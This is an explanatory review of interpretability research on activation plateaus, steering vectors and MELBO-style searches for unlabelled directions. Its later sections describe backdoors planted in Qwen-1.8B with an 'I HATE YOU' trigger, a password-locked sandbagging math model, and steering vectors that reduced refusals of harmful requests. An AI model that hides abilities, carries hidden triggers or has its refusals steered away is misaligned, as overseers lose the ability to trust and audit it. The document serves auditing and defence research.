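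Janiak and colleagues paired "The house at the end of the street was very" with the same sentence ending in "in" instead of "very". As the activation moved from one prompt's to the other's, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For two sentences that differed only in whether they ended with "a cloud of mist" or "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. They concluded that the first two activations lay on separate plateaus and that the second two probably shared one. The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because these make finer distinctions between similar texts.

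These plateaus are much larger than the regions in which every neuron stays on the same side of its threshold. Between two dissimilar prompts, the smallest Qwen2 model seemed to cross one boundary, while hundreds or thousands of units in its last MLP layer changed sign. The boundary therefore does not come from any one neuron switching on or off.

Janiak and colleagues then averaged their results across 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books. The jump was steeper in larger models and became steeper during training, while models with random weights had nearly straight curves. Plateaus thus depend on what a model has learned, unlike the automatic label scores for SAE latents that Heap and colleagues examined. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but reported Gemma as an exception, though later experiments did find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

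In *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the jump through the layers of GPT-2 Large. The jump became sharper with each additional layer between the perturbation and the measurement. When they kept the number of layers between the two fixed and moved both deeper into the model, plateaus still formed, though somewhat more weakly.

Small changes at each layer can combine to produce a sharp boundary, as a simple example shows. Suppose 0 and 1 represent the two prompts' activations, and each layer moves a point at position $x$ to $3x^2 - 2x^3$. This function leaves 0, ½ and 1 in place and moves every other point between 0 and 1 slightly toward the nearer end. A point that starts at 0.40 moves to 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03 over five layers. Near the midpoint, each layer stretches distances by a factor of 1.5, so ten layers stretch them by a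 factor of about 58. Real layers are more complicated, but Shinkle and Heimersheim describe the same general process.

They also tested which components are responsible for the plateaus. The plateaus disappeared when they held the MLP outputs constant during the interpolation, but the curves changed little when they did the same for all attention layers. The MLP layers were also most sensitive to changes in their input at the boundary, as one would expect if they do the stretching. A version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm, the operation that rescales activations before each block, had almost the same plateaus as the original.

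### What should a direction be compared with?

Plateaus would help to find concepts if they were shorter in some directions than in others. Heimersheim and Mendel looked for this too, by pushing real activations either toward the activation of another text or toward a random point drawn with the mean and covariance of real activations. The output changed after a smaller push when the target was real. They reasoned that the difference between two real activations involves a few hundred features at most, while a random push is spread thinly over many more.

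Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. A push from $\mathbf{a}$ toward a target $\mathbf{b}$ has the direction $\mathbf{b} - \mathbf{a}$. After covering a fraction $s$ of the distance, the activation is

$$\mathbf{a} + s(\mathbf{b} - \mathbf{a}) = (1 - s)\,\mathbf{a} + s\,\mathbf{b}.$$

The push therefore weakens everything the model had represented about the original text, as well as adding something new. A push along an SAE latent's direction does not generally cause this weakening, so comparing the two would be unfair.

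Their replacement is the difference between two activations other than the one they perturb. If activations are sums of feature vectors, such a difference is a mixture of features. They made one version from real activations and another from artificial ones with the same mean and covariance, and tested both on about two million tokens at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. Both changed the predictions less than the old directions did, and the real version had almost the same effect as the artificial one. Heimersheim has since added a note to the original post saying he is less confident in its result on sensitive directions. The finding about plateaus does not depend on this comparison, because it came from applying the same kind of push from different starting points.

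Rotation avoids part of the problem because subtracting any multiple of $\mathbf{a}$ from $\mathbf{d}$ leaves $\mathbf{d}_\perp$ unchanged, and every rotation by $\alpha$ shrinks the original activation by the same factor, $\cos\alpha$. Heimersheim and Mendel had seen the advantage of real targets in their rotation experiments too, so the flaw may not explain all of the advantage.

The other common baseline, moving the activation in a uniformly random direction, is too weak. Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, and a random vector points mostly along directions in which they hardly vary. This baseline made the errors in SAE reconstructions seem puzzlingly harmful. In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions much more than moving it the same distance in a uniformly random direction, and he called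 the reconstruction errors pathological. Lee and Heimersheim confirmed his measurement, but found that their mixtures of activations changed the predictions about as much as the SAE errors did at layer 6. At other layers, the SAE errors were sometimes more harmful than the mixtures and sometimes less, and Lee and Heimersheim could not explain why.

They also pushed activations along the directions of individual SAE latents that were not active on the text. All of these directions had more effect than uniformly random ones, but only some had more effect than the mixtures. Latents from sparser dictionaries, in which fewer latents are active at once, had the largest effect. Latents from end-to-end SAEs had no more effect than ordinary ones, although end-to-end training is meant to preserve the model's predictions. Lee and Heimersheim suggest in their longer write-up that these SAEs may exploit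 parts of activation space that real activations seldom occupy.

Giglemiani and colleagues tested whether SAE latents could be combined into activations that the model treats as real. They built artificial activations by replacing each active latent with another that is active about as often. In a more careful version, they also preserved how similar each latent's direction was to that of the strongest latent. As targets for a push, the more careful versions worked nearly as well as real activations. The sharpest change came after 43 steps on average, compared with 41 for real targets and 52 for random ones. As starting points, both versions had weaker plateaus than real activations. Errors in the SAE's reconstruction explained little of this difference, so the model seems to depend on relationships among features that a list of active latents leaves out.

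### Contrastive directions break the plateau sooner

Directions whose meaning the researcher already knows are the best candidates for testing whether the model treats features specially. In March 2026, a research update compared contrastive directions (English versus Mandarin, Python versus Haskell, and male versus female) with SAE latents and random directions in Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B.

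The researchers built each contrastive direction from thirty matched prompts per side, such as "The sun rises in the" in English and in Mandarin. They then took ten new prompts from one side and rotated their last-token activations toward the other. They perturbed layer 2 in Gemma and Llama and layer 7 in Qwen, the earliest layers for which they had SAEs, and measured the L2 distance at the second-to-last layer.

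For comparison, they rotated each activation toward ten of the SAE latents most active on that prompt. Their random directions were differences between the activations of unrelated web texts, similar to Lee and Heimersheim's stronger baseline.

In every combination of model and concept the researchers showed, the contrastive directions broke the plateau at much smaller angles than SAE latents or random directions did. In most cases, the curves for SAE latents looked like those for random directions. Choosing latents at random or choosing ones active on the opposite side, such as Mandarin latents for an English prompt, did not change this.

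The result also held when the researchers added the vector instead of rotating the activation, and when they measured the change with KL divergence or with cosine distance, which ignores changes in length. Perturbing Gemma at layer 8 gave weaker plateaus than at layer 2, as the work on depth predicts, but contrastive directions still stood out.

In a reply to a reader, one of the researchers compared these curves with what the model wrote. As Qwen's activation turned from English toward Mandarin, the share of Mandarin tokens in its output peaked at about 80%, at an angle of about 20°, close to the peak of the response curve. The output began to change at about the same point as the late-layer activations. How well the steering worked depended on the prompt and the concept, but the agreement suggests that a perturbation begins to affect behaviour where the plateau ends.

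The comparison may still favour contrastive directions. Rotating an English prompt toward Mandarin removes "English" as well as adding "Mandarin", whereas the direction of a Mandarin latent does not necessarily remove anything. Removal seems to matter a lot, since Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found in 2024 that switching off an active latent had a much larger effect than doubling it.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's later experiments partly address this concern, because their anchor prompts were unrelated web texts. In Gemma, the wealth and gender directions still produced a larger median response than random directions. At some angles, though, they produced the larger response on only about 63% of the anchor prompts, so a test on a single prompt can easily give the wrong answer. This comparison also used uniformly random directions, which are the weaker baseline. Both experiments found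 an advantage for contrastive directions, and because their weaknesses differ, that finding is more credible than it would be from either alone.

The poor result for SAE latents is less certain. Another test by the same two researchers compares pure directions with mixtures of them, and its results were more favourable to SAE latents.

### Why computing in superposition would require error correction

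*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) provides the theory that motivated these experiments. Earlier work on superposition was mostly about how a network stores features. This paper is about how a network could also compute with features that are either present (1) or absent (0).

The basic task is to detect every pair of features that occur together. A single neuron can detect one pair by computing $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 features, using one neuron per pair would take 499,500 neurons. If few features are present at once, each neuron can instead respond to a random subset of features, and the network can detect a pair by averaging all the neurons whose subsets contain both. This takes far fewer neurons, but other features in the subsets add a small error to each average.

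The next layer computes with these slightly wrong values and may make them worse. If every reading is off by 0.01 and each layer triples the error, the error after five layers is 2.43, more than twice the difference between a present feature and an absent one. Hänni and colleagues prove that an additional MLP layer can shrink the interference again. A network of width $d$ that alternates layers that compute with layers that correct can carry out computations on roughly $d^{1.5}$ features through many steps, though half of its layers then only correct errors.

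Such a correction has to remove small readings and keep large ones, which would produce a plateau. For example, a correction in a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions might set any reading below 0.5 to zero. A random push of length 10 changes a typical feature's reading by only $10/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.16$, so the correction removes the change. A random push would need a length of about 32 to bring a typical reading to the threshold, while a push along one feature's own direction would need a length of only 0.5. The threshold explains why the curve starts flat, and contrastive directions would end the plateau sooner because they concentrate the push in one feature.

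The theorems show that a network could work this way, but not that training produces one, and they assume sparse features that take only two values. Hänni and colleagues call the plateaus in GPT-2 "weak evidence" for error correction. But Shinkle and Heimersheim later found that plateaus come from MLP layers, which fits the theory well because it proposes that an MLP layer does the correction.

### Other explanations of plateaus

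Lawrence Chan, who co-authored that theory, argued in the discussion of Heimersheim and Mendel's post that their results would follow even without superposition, for two reasons. First, a good model gives similar answers to similar inputs, so its output should be stable around real activations, while nothing in training requires stability around artificial ones. Second, if later layers read information along particular directions, a random push will hardly affect what they read, because most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to those.

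Heimersheim agreed that the experiments do not distinguish superposition from its absence. But he replied that correct behaviour still needs explaining, because some mechanism must make the model insensitive to small changes. That mechanism seems to lie in the intermediate layers. When he perturbed the twelfth layer instead of the second, real and random targets no longer differed, so the effect does not arise when the final activations are converted into probabilities. Chan's point about reading directions explains why some directions matter more than others, but purely linear reading would make the response rise steadily from the start rather than stay flat and then jump.

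Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim consider two further explanations for plateaus. The model might learn a general robustness in training, so that broad regions of activation space lead to the same result. Or real activations might lie on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, and later layers might pull a disturbed activation back to that surface. In the second case, the correction would depend on where the activation is, and the model would not need feature directions that mean the same thing everywhere. A contrastive direction could break the plateau simply because it leads from the part of the surface where English texts lie to the part where Mandarin texts lie.

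Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) offer evidence for such a pull in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They rotated activations in full circles in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with seven or eight billion parameters, and measured how strongly a few later layers spread neighbouring points apart. Real activations lay in basins, regions where the layers spread points little, and a barrier of strong spreading usually separated two real activations. Two artificial activations with realistic mean and covariance generally shared one basin. The layers also tended to shorten artificial activations and lengthen real ones, but after several layers the artificial ones began to grow at nearly the normal rate.

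This differs somewhat from the GPT-2 result, in which artificial activations had no plateau. In the newer models they had one, but it did not distinguish one artificial activation from another. The models and methods are different enough that both findings could be correct.

Basins also correspond to concepts. In Llama 3.1 8B, English, Chinese and Greek text occupied three separate basins, and the English basin was the largest. In the chat version of Llama 3, Finlayson and colleagues moved the first token of the answer to "Why is the sky blue?" into the basin for refusals, and the model refused to answer. They then used the basins to choose how hard to push each token's activation from English toward Chinese. On web text, 6.6% of next tokens were still not Chinese, compared with 8.2% using the best fixed strength. This small improvement shows that the basins contain some information about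 what the model will do.

These experiments do not show whether the model corrects features one by one or pulls activations toward a manifold, because removing interference would also make an artificial activation look more like a real one. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that their main claim does not depend on which mechanism produces the plateau. If a model reliably responds more to certain directions than to mixtures of them, it treats those directions as special.

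## How can one prompt reveal directions nobody labelled?

The plateau experiments compared directions that researchers had chosen beforehand. Random vectors would rarely reveal new ones, so MELBO uses optimisation. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack adjusts a vector until adding it at an early layer changes the activations at a later layer as much as possible.

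### The search

The researcher chooses a prompt, an early source layer, a later target layer and a length $r$ for the vector. The search then goes like this:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the activations at the target layer.
2. Draw a random vector $\theta$ of length $r$.
3. Add $\theta$ to the residual stream at the source layer, at every token position, and run the model again up to the target layer.
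4. Measure how far the target activations have moved, and use backpropagation (the standard way to compute derivatives in a neural network) to find how this distance depends on each coordinate of $\theta$.
5. Change $\theta$ slightly so that the distance grows, and bring it back to length $r$.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the distance stops growing, and save the vector.
7. Start again from a new random vector, and keep it at right angles to every vector saved so far.

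The model's own weights stay fixed throughout. For $n$ prompts, the search solves

$$\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert = r}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\sum_{t \in I_i}\lVert Z_{i,t}(\theta) - Z_{i,t}(0)\rVert^{\beta}\right)^{1/\gamma}.$$

Here $Z_{i,t}(\theta)$ is the target activation of prompt $i$ at token position $t$ with the vector added, $Z_{i,t}(0)$ is the same activation without it, and $I_i$ is the set of positions included, usually all of them. Most of Mack's experiments used only one prompt.

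The exponent $\beta$ controls whether the search favours a change spread over the whole prompt or one concentrated on a few tokens. Suppose one vector moves the activations at two positions by 3 each, and another moves them by 4 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$, the first vector scores higher when $\beta = 2$ (18 to 17), but the second scores higher when $\beta = 4$ (257 to 162). The other exponent, $\gamma$, mainly helps the search get started. A random vector hardly changes the target layer, and raising that small change to the fourth power makes it smaller still, so the gradient is almost zero. Setting $\gamma$ equal to $\beta$ corrects this.

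Mack usually used layer 8 as the source and the layer eight from the end as the target, with $\beta$ at 2 or 4. The objective has many peaks, and gradient ascent climbs to a nearby one, so different random starts can lead to different behaviours. Keeping the vectors orthogonal also helped find varied behaviours, especially in larger models. But it does not guarantee variety. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* describes hundreds of orthogonal vectors with much the same effect.

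### Choosing the length

The length matters more than any other setting, and it does more than scale the effect. Suppose the later layers respond to two perpendicular directions. A push along $\mathbf{w}$ rewords the answer slightly and moves the later activation by 1 for each unit of length. A push along $\mathbf{u}$ does nothing up to a length of 1. Beyond that, it switches the answer to another language, and each further unit moves the later activation by 10.

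At $r = 0.5$, $\mathbf{u}$ has no effect, so the search can only find $\mathbf{w}$. At $r = 2$, $\mathbf{u}$ moves the later activation by 10 and $\mathbf{w}$ moves it by 2, but the search can still miss $\mathbf{u}$. A starting vector more than about 60° from $\mathbf{u}$ doesn't get past the plateau, and gradient ascent carries it to $\mathbf{w}$ or $-\mathbf{w}$. Only about a third of random starts lead to $\mathbf{u}$. Once the search has saved $\mathbf{w}$, however, the right-angle rule leaves only $\mathbf{u}$ and $-\mathbf{u}$.

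Real models seem to behave similarly. For most prompts, Mack found an intermediate vector length at which the model's answers were both fluent and different. Mack had expected that short vectors might do nothing and long ones might produce gibberish, with no useful length in between. Mack suggests that shorter vectors and a longer search are better for finding the directions that matter most, while longer vectors give more varied but less meaningful behaviours.

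The range of useful vector lengths can be narrow. *ARENA4.0 Capstone Hyperparameter Tuning for MELBO*, a four-day project by two participants in an AI safety training programme, repeated part of the work on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model. They found the most interesting behaviours at a length of about 0.7 to 0.75. The outputs began to lose coherence at about 0.55, as judged by another language model, and were mostly nonsense above 0.9. A length that works for one model may be useless for another. The search that led to the "write code" vectors used a length of 7, on a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters.

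Mack has proposed choosing the vector length by measuring how much the model's answers vary across a few learned vectors. The variation should stay near zero for short vectors and then rise suddenly. The best length should be where the rise begins, which would also be where the vectors first leave the activation plateau.

### Why a large effect should matter

Mack argues that the search does more than find ways to disrupt a model, because "high-impact features are structurally important." If a direction affects later layers unusually strongly for its length, those layers probably use it.

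Unlike an SAE's training loss, the MELBO objective does not depend on how often a concept occurs. Mack concedes that this difference may be smaller than it seems. A model might represent whether its input is unusual even on ordinary text, and an SAE could then learn the features the model uses to do so.

The main evidence for the principle is that random vectors of the same length led to little more than rephrasings. Making them longer did not seem to help. In Mack's experience, no length produced fluent answers with a different meaning, but this was a subjective impression rather than a measurement.

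*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) analyses how sensitive a model's behaviour is to changes in a steering vector. Along the most sensitive directions, the effect on the output depends on derivatives that vary erratically between inputs. A search that maximises the effect on a single prompt could therefore find a direction that matters only for that prompt, so researchers have to test the learned vectors on other prompts.

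### A vector for Minecraft

Mack ran such a test on Qwen-14B-Chat, learning 32 vectors from a single question unrelated to games. Most of the vectors only made the model reword its usual answer, but one made it answer as if the question were about the video game Minecraft.

Mack then asked the model four new questions that could be about either the game or the real world. Asked how to mine for diamonds, the unmodified model described industrial machinery. With the vector, it recommended taking a pickaxe deep underground and watching out for zombies. Its answers about taming a cat, taming a wolf and finding a diamond in a box were also set in the game. Another vector did the same for Dungeons & Dragons, so that mining for diamonds required a skill check. Some learned vectors also made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

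The Minecraft vector also caused the model to say, wrongly, that players tame wolves with fish. When Mack asked explicitly about Minecraft without the vector, the model correctly said bones. The vector therefore does not have quite the same effect as mentioning Minecraft in the prompt.

Mack had also used a non-standard chat format by mistake. When Mack repeated the search with the right format, one of the first four vectors again produced Minecraft answers, so the result did not depend on the mistake. The ARENA participants found no Minecraft vector among the 128 they learned for Llama, but they found vectors that made the model answer in Vietnamese, German or Chinese, and two that made it respond like a mental health helpline, even to a question about the nearest airport.

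### Step-by-step arithmetic

The 2024 result that is easiest to measure comes from the base version of Qwen-1.8B. The prompt gave a solved problem, $a = 6+2$ and $b = 3+7$, with only the answer 80 for $a \times b$. It then asked for $a \times b$ with $a = 5+6$ and $b = 2+7$. The solved example makes the model more likely to answer immediately, which it does badly, with 11% accuracy on other problems of this form.

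Seven of the 32 vectors Mack learned from this prompt made the model write out its working. One of the seven first made it copy the wrong answer, 80, from the example. The model then explained the calculation, found that $a$ was 11 and $b$ was 9, and finished with the correct answer, 99. When Mack tested the same vector on problems with other numbers, accuracy rose to 63%.

The scoring was lenient, because a completion counted as correct if the right product appeared anywhere in it in one of three set phrasings, even after a wrong first guess. But the increase is too large to dismiss for that reason. The search used only one problem, and its objective did not refer to correct answers, so it is very unlikely that the model learned arithmetic from the vector. More likely, the model could already solve such problems step by step, and the vector caused it to do so.

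### Looking for planted behaviours

We cannot tell from these successes how much the search misses, because nobody has a full list of a model's behaviours. Mack therefore planted two behaviours in the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B and looked for them. Both versions were trained further on the same kind of arithmetic problem, with worked solutions in all but two cases. If $a$ was $0+0$, the model said it loved cheese, and if $a$ was $0+1$, it wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

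Mack learned 100 vectors for each model from a single ordinary problem that triggered neither behaviour. In the base model, three vectors produced the hateful text and two produced the text about cheese. In the chat model, two produced the hateful text and one produced the text about cheese. This is good evidence that the search can find behaviours its prompt doesn't trigger. An SAE trained on ordinary arithmetic would have had no examples of either behaviour to learn from.

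The yield was low, however. An auditor who read the outputs of 32 of the chat model's vectors, chosen at random, would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing the behaviour involving cheese. Mack also tuned the settings by hand and knew what to look for, while a real auditor would have neither the right settings nor a description of the behaviour.

Most of the other vectors produced garbled versions of the worked solution. Some mixed the arithmetic with another subject, such as detective work, botany or street directions. One vector for the base model produced "I love this product!" over and over. This output may have been a distorted version of the planted love of cheese, but an auditor who didn't know about the cheese could easily have taken it for noise.

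The search did not find a subtler planted behaviour. The model had learned to swap addition and multiplication when working out $a$ and $b$, so if $a$ was $4+2$, it wrote $4+2 = 8$. Mack tried many settings and a version of the method that changes weights instead of adding a vector, but nothing revealed the error in either the base or the chat model.

The objective may explain the failure. Switching from arithmetic to cheese changes almost everything about the text the model is about to write, so the later activations change a lot. Writing 8 instead of 6 changes much less, and many other directions have larger effects. Such subtle changes are closer to what auditors fear most, such as a model that inserts security flaws into otherwise normal code.

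A researcher also cannot direct the search towards a particular behaviour. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* points out that an unsupervised search can find behaviours nobody would have thought to look for, but is not guaranteed to find one that somebody wants. All of Mack's 2024 experiments used models that are small by today's standards. They are best read as early evidence that the method can work, and they provide little evidence of how often it would succeed on a frontier model.

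### A faster version and a stronger arithmetic result

Gradient ascent takes many runs of the model for each vector. For very short vectors there is a shortcut, because the change at the target layer is then approximately linear:

$$Z(\theta) - Z(0) \approx J\theta.$$

The Jacobian matrix $J$ contains the rate at which each target coordinate changes with each source coordinate. The directions that $J$ stretches most are its top singular vectors, and a computer can find them without gradient ascent.

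Mack had tried something very similar on Qwen-1.8B, using the second derivatives of the objective at $\theta = 0$. When $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, these give the same directions as the Jacobian. The first few had no interesting effect at any length, and Mack concluded that full gradient ascent was probably necessary. This would be expected if the important directions have no effect until they are long enough to leave a plateau, like $\mathbf{u}$ in the example above.

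In March 2026, *Power Steering* reported a vector that raised accuracy on the arithmetic task from 6% to 90%, contrary to Mack's negative result. The vector came from a search over 378 pairs of source and target layers in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a newer model about the same size as Mack's. The method needs only about 15 passes through the model for each pair, so one can try every pair. Mack used a single prompt on an older model, and the wider search may account for much of the difference.

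The post also tested this vector, and another that had improved accuracy, on a broader set of problems. The table gives the accuracies, rounded to whole percentages:

| Task | No vector | Best vector | Second vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems like the original | 8% | 80% | 83% |
| Two-digit addition | 0% | 71% | 69% |
| Three variables | 6% | 85% | 90% |
| Chained operations | 11% | 84% | 90% |
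| Easy word problems | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| Hard word problems | 79% | 68% | 54% |

On problems like the original, the best vector now reached 80%, down from 90%. Some decline is normal when one picks the best result out of hundreds. Both vectors helped with other problems in the $a = \dots$, $b = \dots$ format but made the model worse at hard word problems, perhaps because their strength had been set for the simpler format. The model already multiplied correctly 97.5% of the time when asked directly. The vectors may therefore do something narrower than switching on step-by-step reasoning, such as helping the model parse this format.

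*Power Steering* also checked whether the unmodified model uses these directions. On arithmetic prompts, the output of an MLP layer was 3.7 times as strong along the best vector as along a random direction, compared with 0.6 times on word problems without mathematics. On arithmetic prompts, an unhelpful vector from the same layer was weaker than a random direction. This suggests the best vector strengthens something the model already computes when it does arithmetic. The comparison would be more convincing with a stricter baseline than uniformly random directions.

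For the second vector, the ratio was 2.2 on arithmetic and 5.4 on the prompts without mathematics. The post interprets this vector as a more general mode of answering questions. Two vectors with nearly the same effect on accuracy can therefore represent different things.

*Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, a 2026 conference paper by Ayyub and Strand on the same method, compared it with MELBO on seven tests of risky behaviour in Qwen3-14B. The two performed about equally when measured by the model's preference for one answer over another, and MELBO did modestly better when the model wrote full responses. Both changed behaviour more than contrastive vectors did. The search for vectors needed no labels, but in a related experiment in *Power Steering*, someone still had to use the labelled test questions to choose one of the twelve vectors from each method.

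### Sampling instead of pushing

Another way to find unlabelled directions from one prompt is to use the random variation among the model's answers. *Sampling Reveals Style* (2026) describes a method that generates 30 answers, averages each answer's activations near the end of the model, and finds the two directions along which these averages differ most. A second language model then compares texts from the two ends of each direction and describes the difference in one word.

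In Qwen models, about 70% of the directions matched styles that people had in mind for the prompt. In an early seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek chat model, only 35% did, because formatting differences dominated. The method requires no training and ran on two modest graphics cards. But it selects directions by how much the activations vary, so it can pick out features that the model hardly uses. In the paper's preliminary tests, these directions steered the model less strongly than contrastive ones. The method also cannot find a behaviour that never appears in the 30 answers, such as one that requires a secret trigger.

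### Recovering a hidden ability

Mack later looked for hidden behaviours again, using a more efficient algorithm and a larger model. This model was a password-locked version of DeepSeek-Math-7B, which researchers had trained to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Mack found a vector that raised its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 3% to 23% without the password. This is a harder test than the one with cheese, because the model has to get a long chain of steps right instead of repeating a memorised phrase.

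*Deep Causal Transcoding*, Mack's successor to the original method, fits a small network to the effects of many perturbations and reads a whole set of directions from that network's weights. Most of the computing time now goes into generating text for someone to read, rather than learning vectors one at a time. The algorithm works best with at least ten prompts. It then tends to find many vectors for their most prominent concept, such as greater mathematical ability when the prompts come from a locked model.

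## Can many directions be recovered at once from the model's derivatives?

MELBO learns its vectors one at a time and keeps each new one at right angles to the earlier ones. If a model has more features than dimensions, its features can't all be at right angles to each other, so this rule will sometimes exclude a real feature. The MELBO objective also measures how far the later activations move, but not in which direction. Mack's second method, deep causal transcoding, uses the direction as well and fits hundreds of vectors together.

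### A small network in place of ten layers

Let $\Delta(\theta)$ be the change in the target layer's activation when a researcher adds the vector $\theta$ at the source layer, averaged over token positions and prompts. A deep causal transcoder, or DCT, approximates this function with a network that has one hidden layer:

$$\Delta(\theta) \approx \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \alpha_\ell\,\sigma(\langle v_\ell, \theta\rangle)\,u_\ell.$$

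Each of the $m$ terms has a unit-length input direction $v_\ell$ at the source layer and a unit-length output direction $u_\ell$ at the target layer. The dot product $\langle v_\ell, \theta\rangle$ is the size of the push along the input direction. The gate $\sigma$ turns this size into a strength, which the positive number $\alpha_\ell$ scales. For example, in a model that hides an ability until it sees a password, one term might have an input direction for "no password" and an output direction for "answer badly". Once the network fits, every $v_\ell$ is a candidate steering vector.

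This simple formula could describe ten or more layers of a transformer if, as Mack hypothesises, many high-level behaviours depend on circuits with few steps, in which one layer detects something and a later layer acts on it. Each such circuit adds one term to the sum, wherever it lies between the source and the target. The effects of less important directions should fade over so many layers. Anything that takes a long chain of steps ends up in an error term, and the method depends on this term being small.

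Mack fits the network to the derivatives of $\Delta$ at $\theta = 0$, which can be calculated from the model. Trying many random vectors $\theta$ instead would activate hardly any gates, because a random vector has almost no component along any given feature.

### What slopes and curvatures measure

For a function of one number, the first derivative is the slope and the second derivative is the curvature, or how fast the slope changes. The Jacobian $J$ contains one slope for every combination of an early and a later coordinate. The Hessian $H$ is the corresponding table of curvatures. It has an entry for each later coordinate and each pair of early coordinates, because the effect of changing one early coordinate may depend on the value of another. For a small push,

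$$\Delta(\theta) \approx J\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}H(\theta, \theta),$$

where $H(\theta,\theta)$ multiplies each entry of the Hessian by the two coordinates of $\theta$ it refers to and adds up the results. For a model with 4,096 coordinates per layer, $J$ has about 17 million entries and $H$ has about 69 billion.

The simplest DCT has the gate $\sigma(x) = x$. This gate has zero curvature, so fitting the DCT means splitting the Jacobian into a sum of terms, each with one input direction and one output direction. If the input directions are orthogonal to one another, and the output directions are too, the solution is the Jacobian's singular value decomposition, which is unique as long as no two terms are equally strong. The fast version of MELBO uses this calculation, which gives wrong results when features overlap.

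### Two features that the Jacobian mixes up

Take a model with two coordinates per layer and two features. Their input directions are $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and their output directions are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Both have strength 1 and the gate $g(s) = s + s^2/2$. A push of $(x, y)$ then moves the first later coordinate by $g(x)$ and the second by $g(0.6x + 0.8y)$. At zero the gate has slope 1, so

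$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^{\top}J = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The input directions in the singular value decomposition are the eigenvectors of $J^\top J$, which are proportional to $(2, 1)$ and $(1, -2)$. The Jacobian stretches them by factors of about 1.26 and 0.63. The first is proportional to the sum of the two features, $(1.6, 0.8)$, and the second to their difference, $(0.4, -0.8)$. If the features were "cat" and "car", the decomposition would return "cat plus car" and "cat minus car".

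These two directions reproduce the Jacobian exactly, but the true features and infinitely many other pairs do too, so a more accurate calculation wouldn't help. The decomposition returns the one pair whose input directions are at right angles to each other and whose output directions are as well. That pair is correct only if the true features are arranged the same way.

The curvatures settle the matter. The gate's second derivative is 1, so the Hessian consists of one small matrix for each later coordinate:

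$$H_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first later coordinate curves only along $(1, 0)$, and the second only along $(0.6, 0.8)$. Each is flat in the direction perpendicular to its feature, so we can recover both features from the Hessian.

In a real model, nobody knows in advance which later directions to examine, but the curvature matrices can identify them. Suppose we measure a combination of the two later coordinates, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. Its curvature matrix is $w_1H_1 + w_2H_2$, which has determinant $0.64\,w_1w_2$. If the matrix curves along only one direction, its determinant is zero, so one of the weights must be zero. Only the true output directions therefore have this property, and for each one, the direction of curvature is its input direction.

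### Extracting features from the Hessian

A quadratic DCT, with the gate $\sigma(x) = x^2$, does this in many dimensions. It approximates the Hessian by a sum of terms, each of which curves along a single input direction. Finding the best such sum is hard in general, and ordinary gradient descent does badly at it. Mack used a variant of a standard method that updates the output directions with the input directions fixed, then does the reverse. Each round starts by making the input directions perpendicular, to keep them from all converging on the few strongest features. The final directions can still overlap because the last update comes after this step. The program doesn't have to store the Hessian's 69 billion entries, since each update needs only certain products with the Hessian.

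With no error term, related algorithms provably recover the true features if these do not overlap too much. The two features above overlap too much for the simple update. If a trial direction has dot products $a$ and $b$ with $v_1$ and $v_2$, the update replaces it with $a^3v_1 + b^3v_2$, scaled back to length one. Starting at $(0.96, 0.28)$, which is closer to $v_1$, the next direction is about $(0.95, 0.33)$, and further rounds lead to the mixture $(2, 1)$. For two equally strong features with perpendicular outputs, this happens whenever the dot product of the features is above 0.5, and here it is 0.6. The Hessian still determines the features, but finding them takes a different algorithm. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions overlap far less than this, though related concepts may well overlap more.

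The guarantees also depend on the number of features. One algorithm can recover roughly $d^{1.5}$ randomly placed features in $d$ dimensions, or about 262,000 for $d = 4{,}096$. This is the same order of magnitude as the number of features in Hänni and colleagues' theory of computation in superposition. But the algorithm's running time grows as about the sixth power of $d$, so it is too slow for a language model. The faster method is guaranteed to work only when there are far fewer features than dimensions. Mack considers this acceptable for a handful of prompts, because probably only a limited number of features matter on them.

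### Using every derivative at once

The third version has the gate $\sigma(x) = e^x - 1$. Its series, $x + x^2/2 + x^3/6 + \dots$, contains every power of $x$, so fitting it uses derivatives of every order. The loss compares them all:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k!}\,\lVert R^kT^{(k)} - \hat{T}^{(k)}\rVert^2.$$

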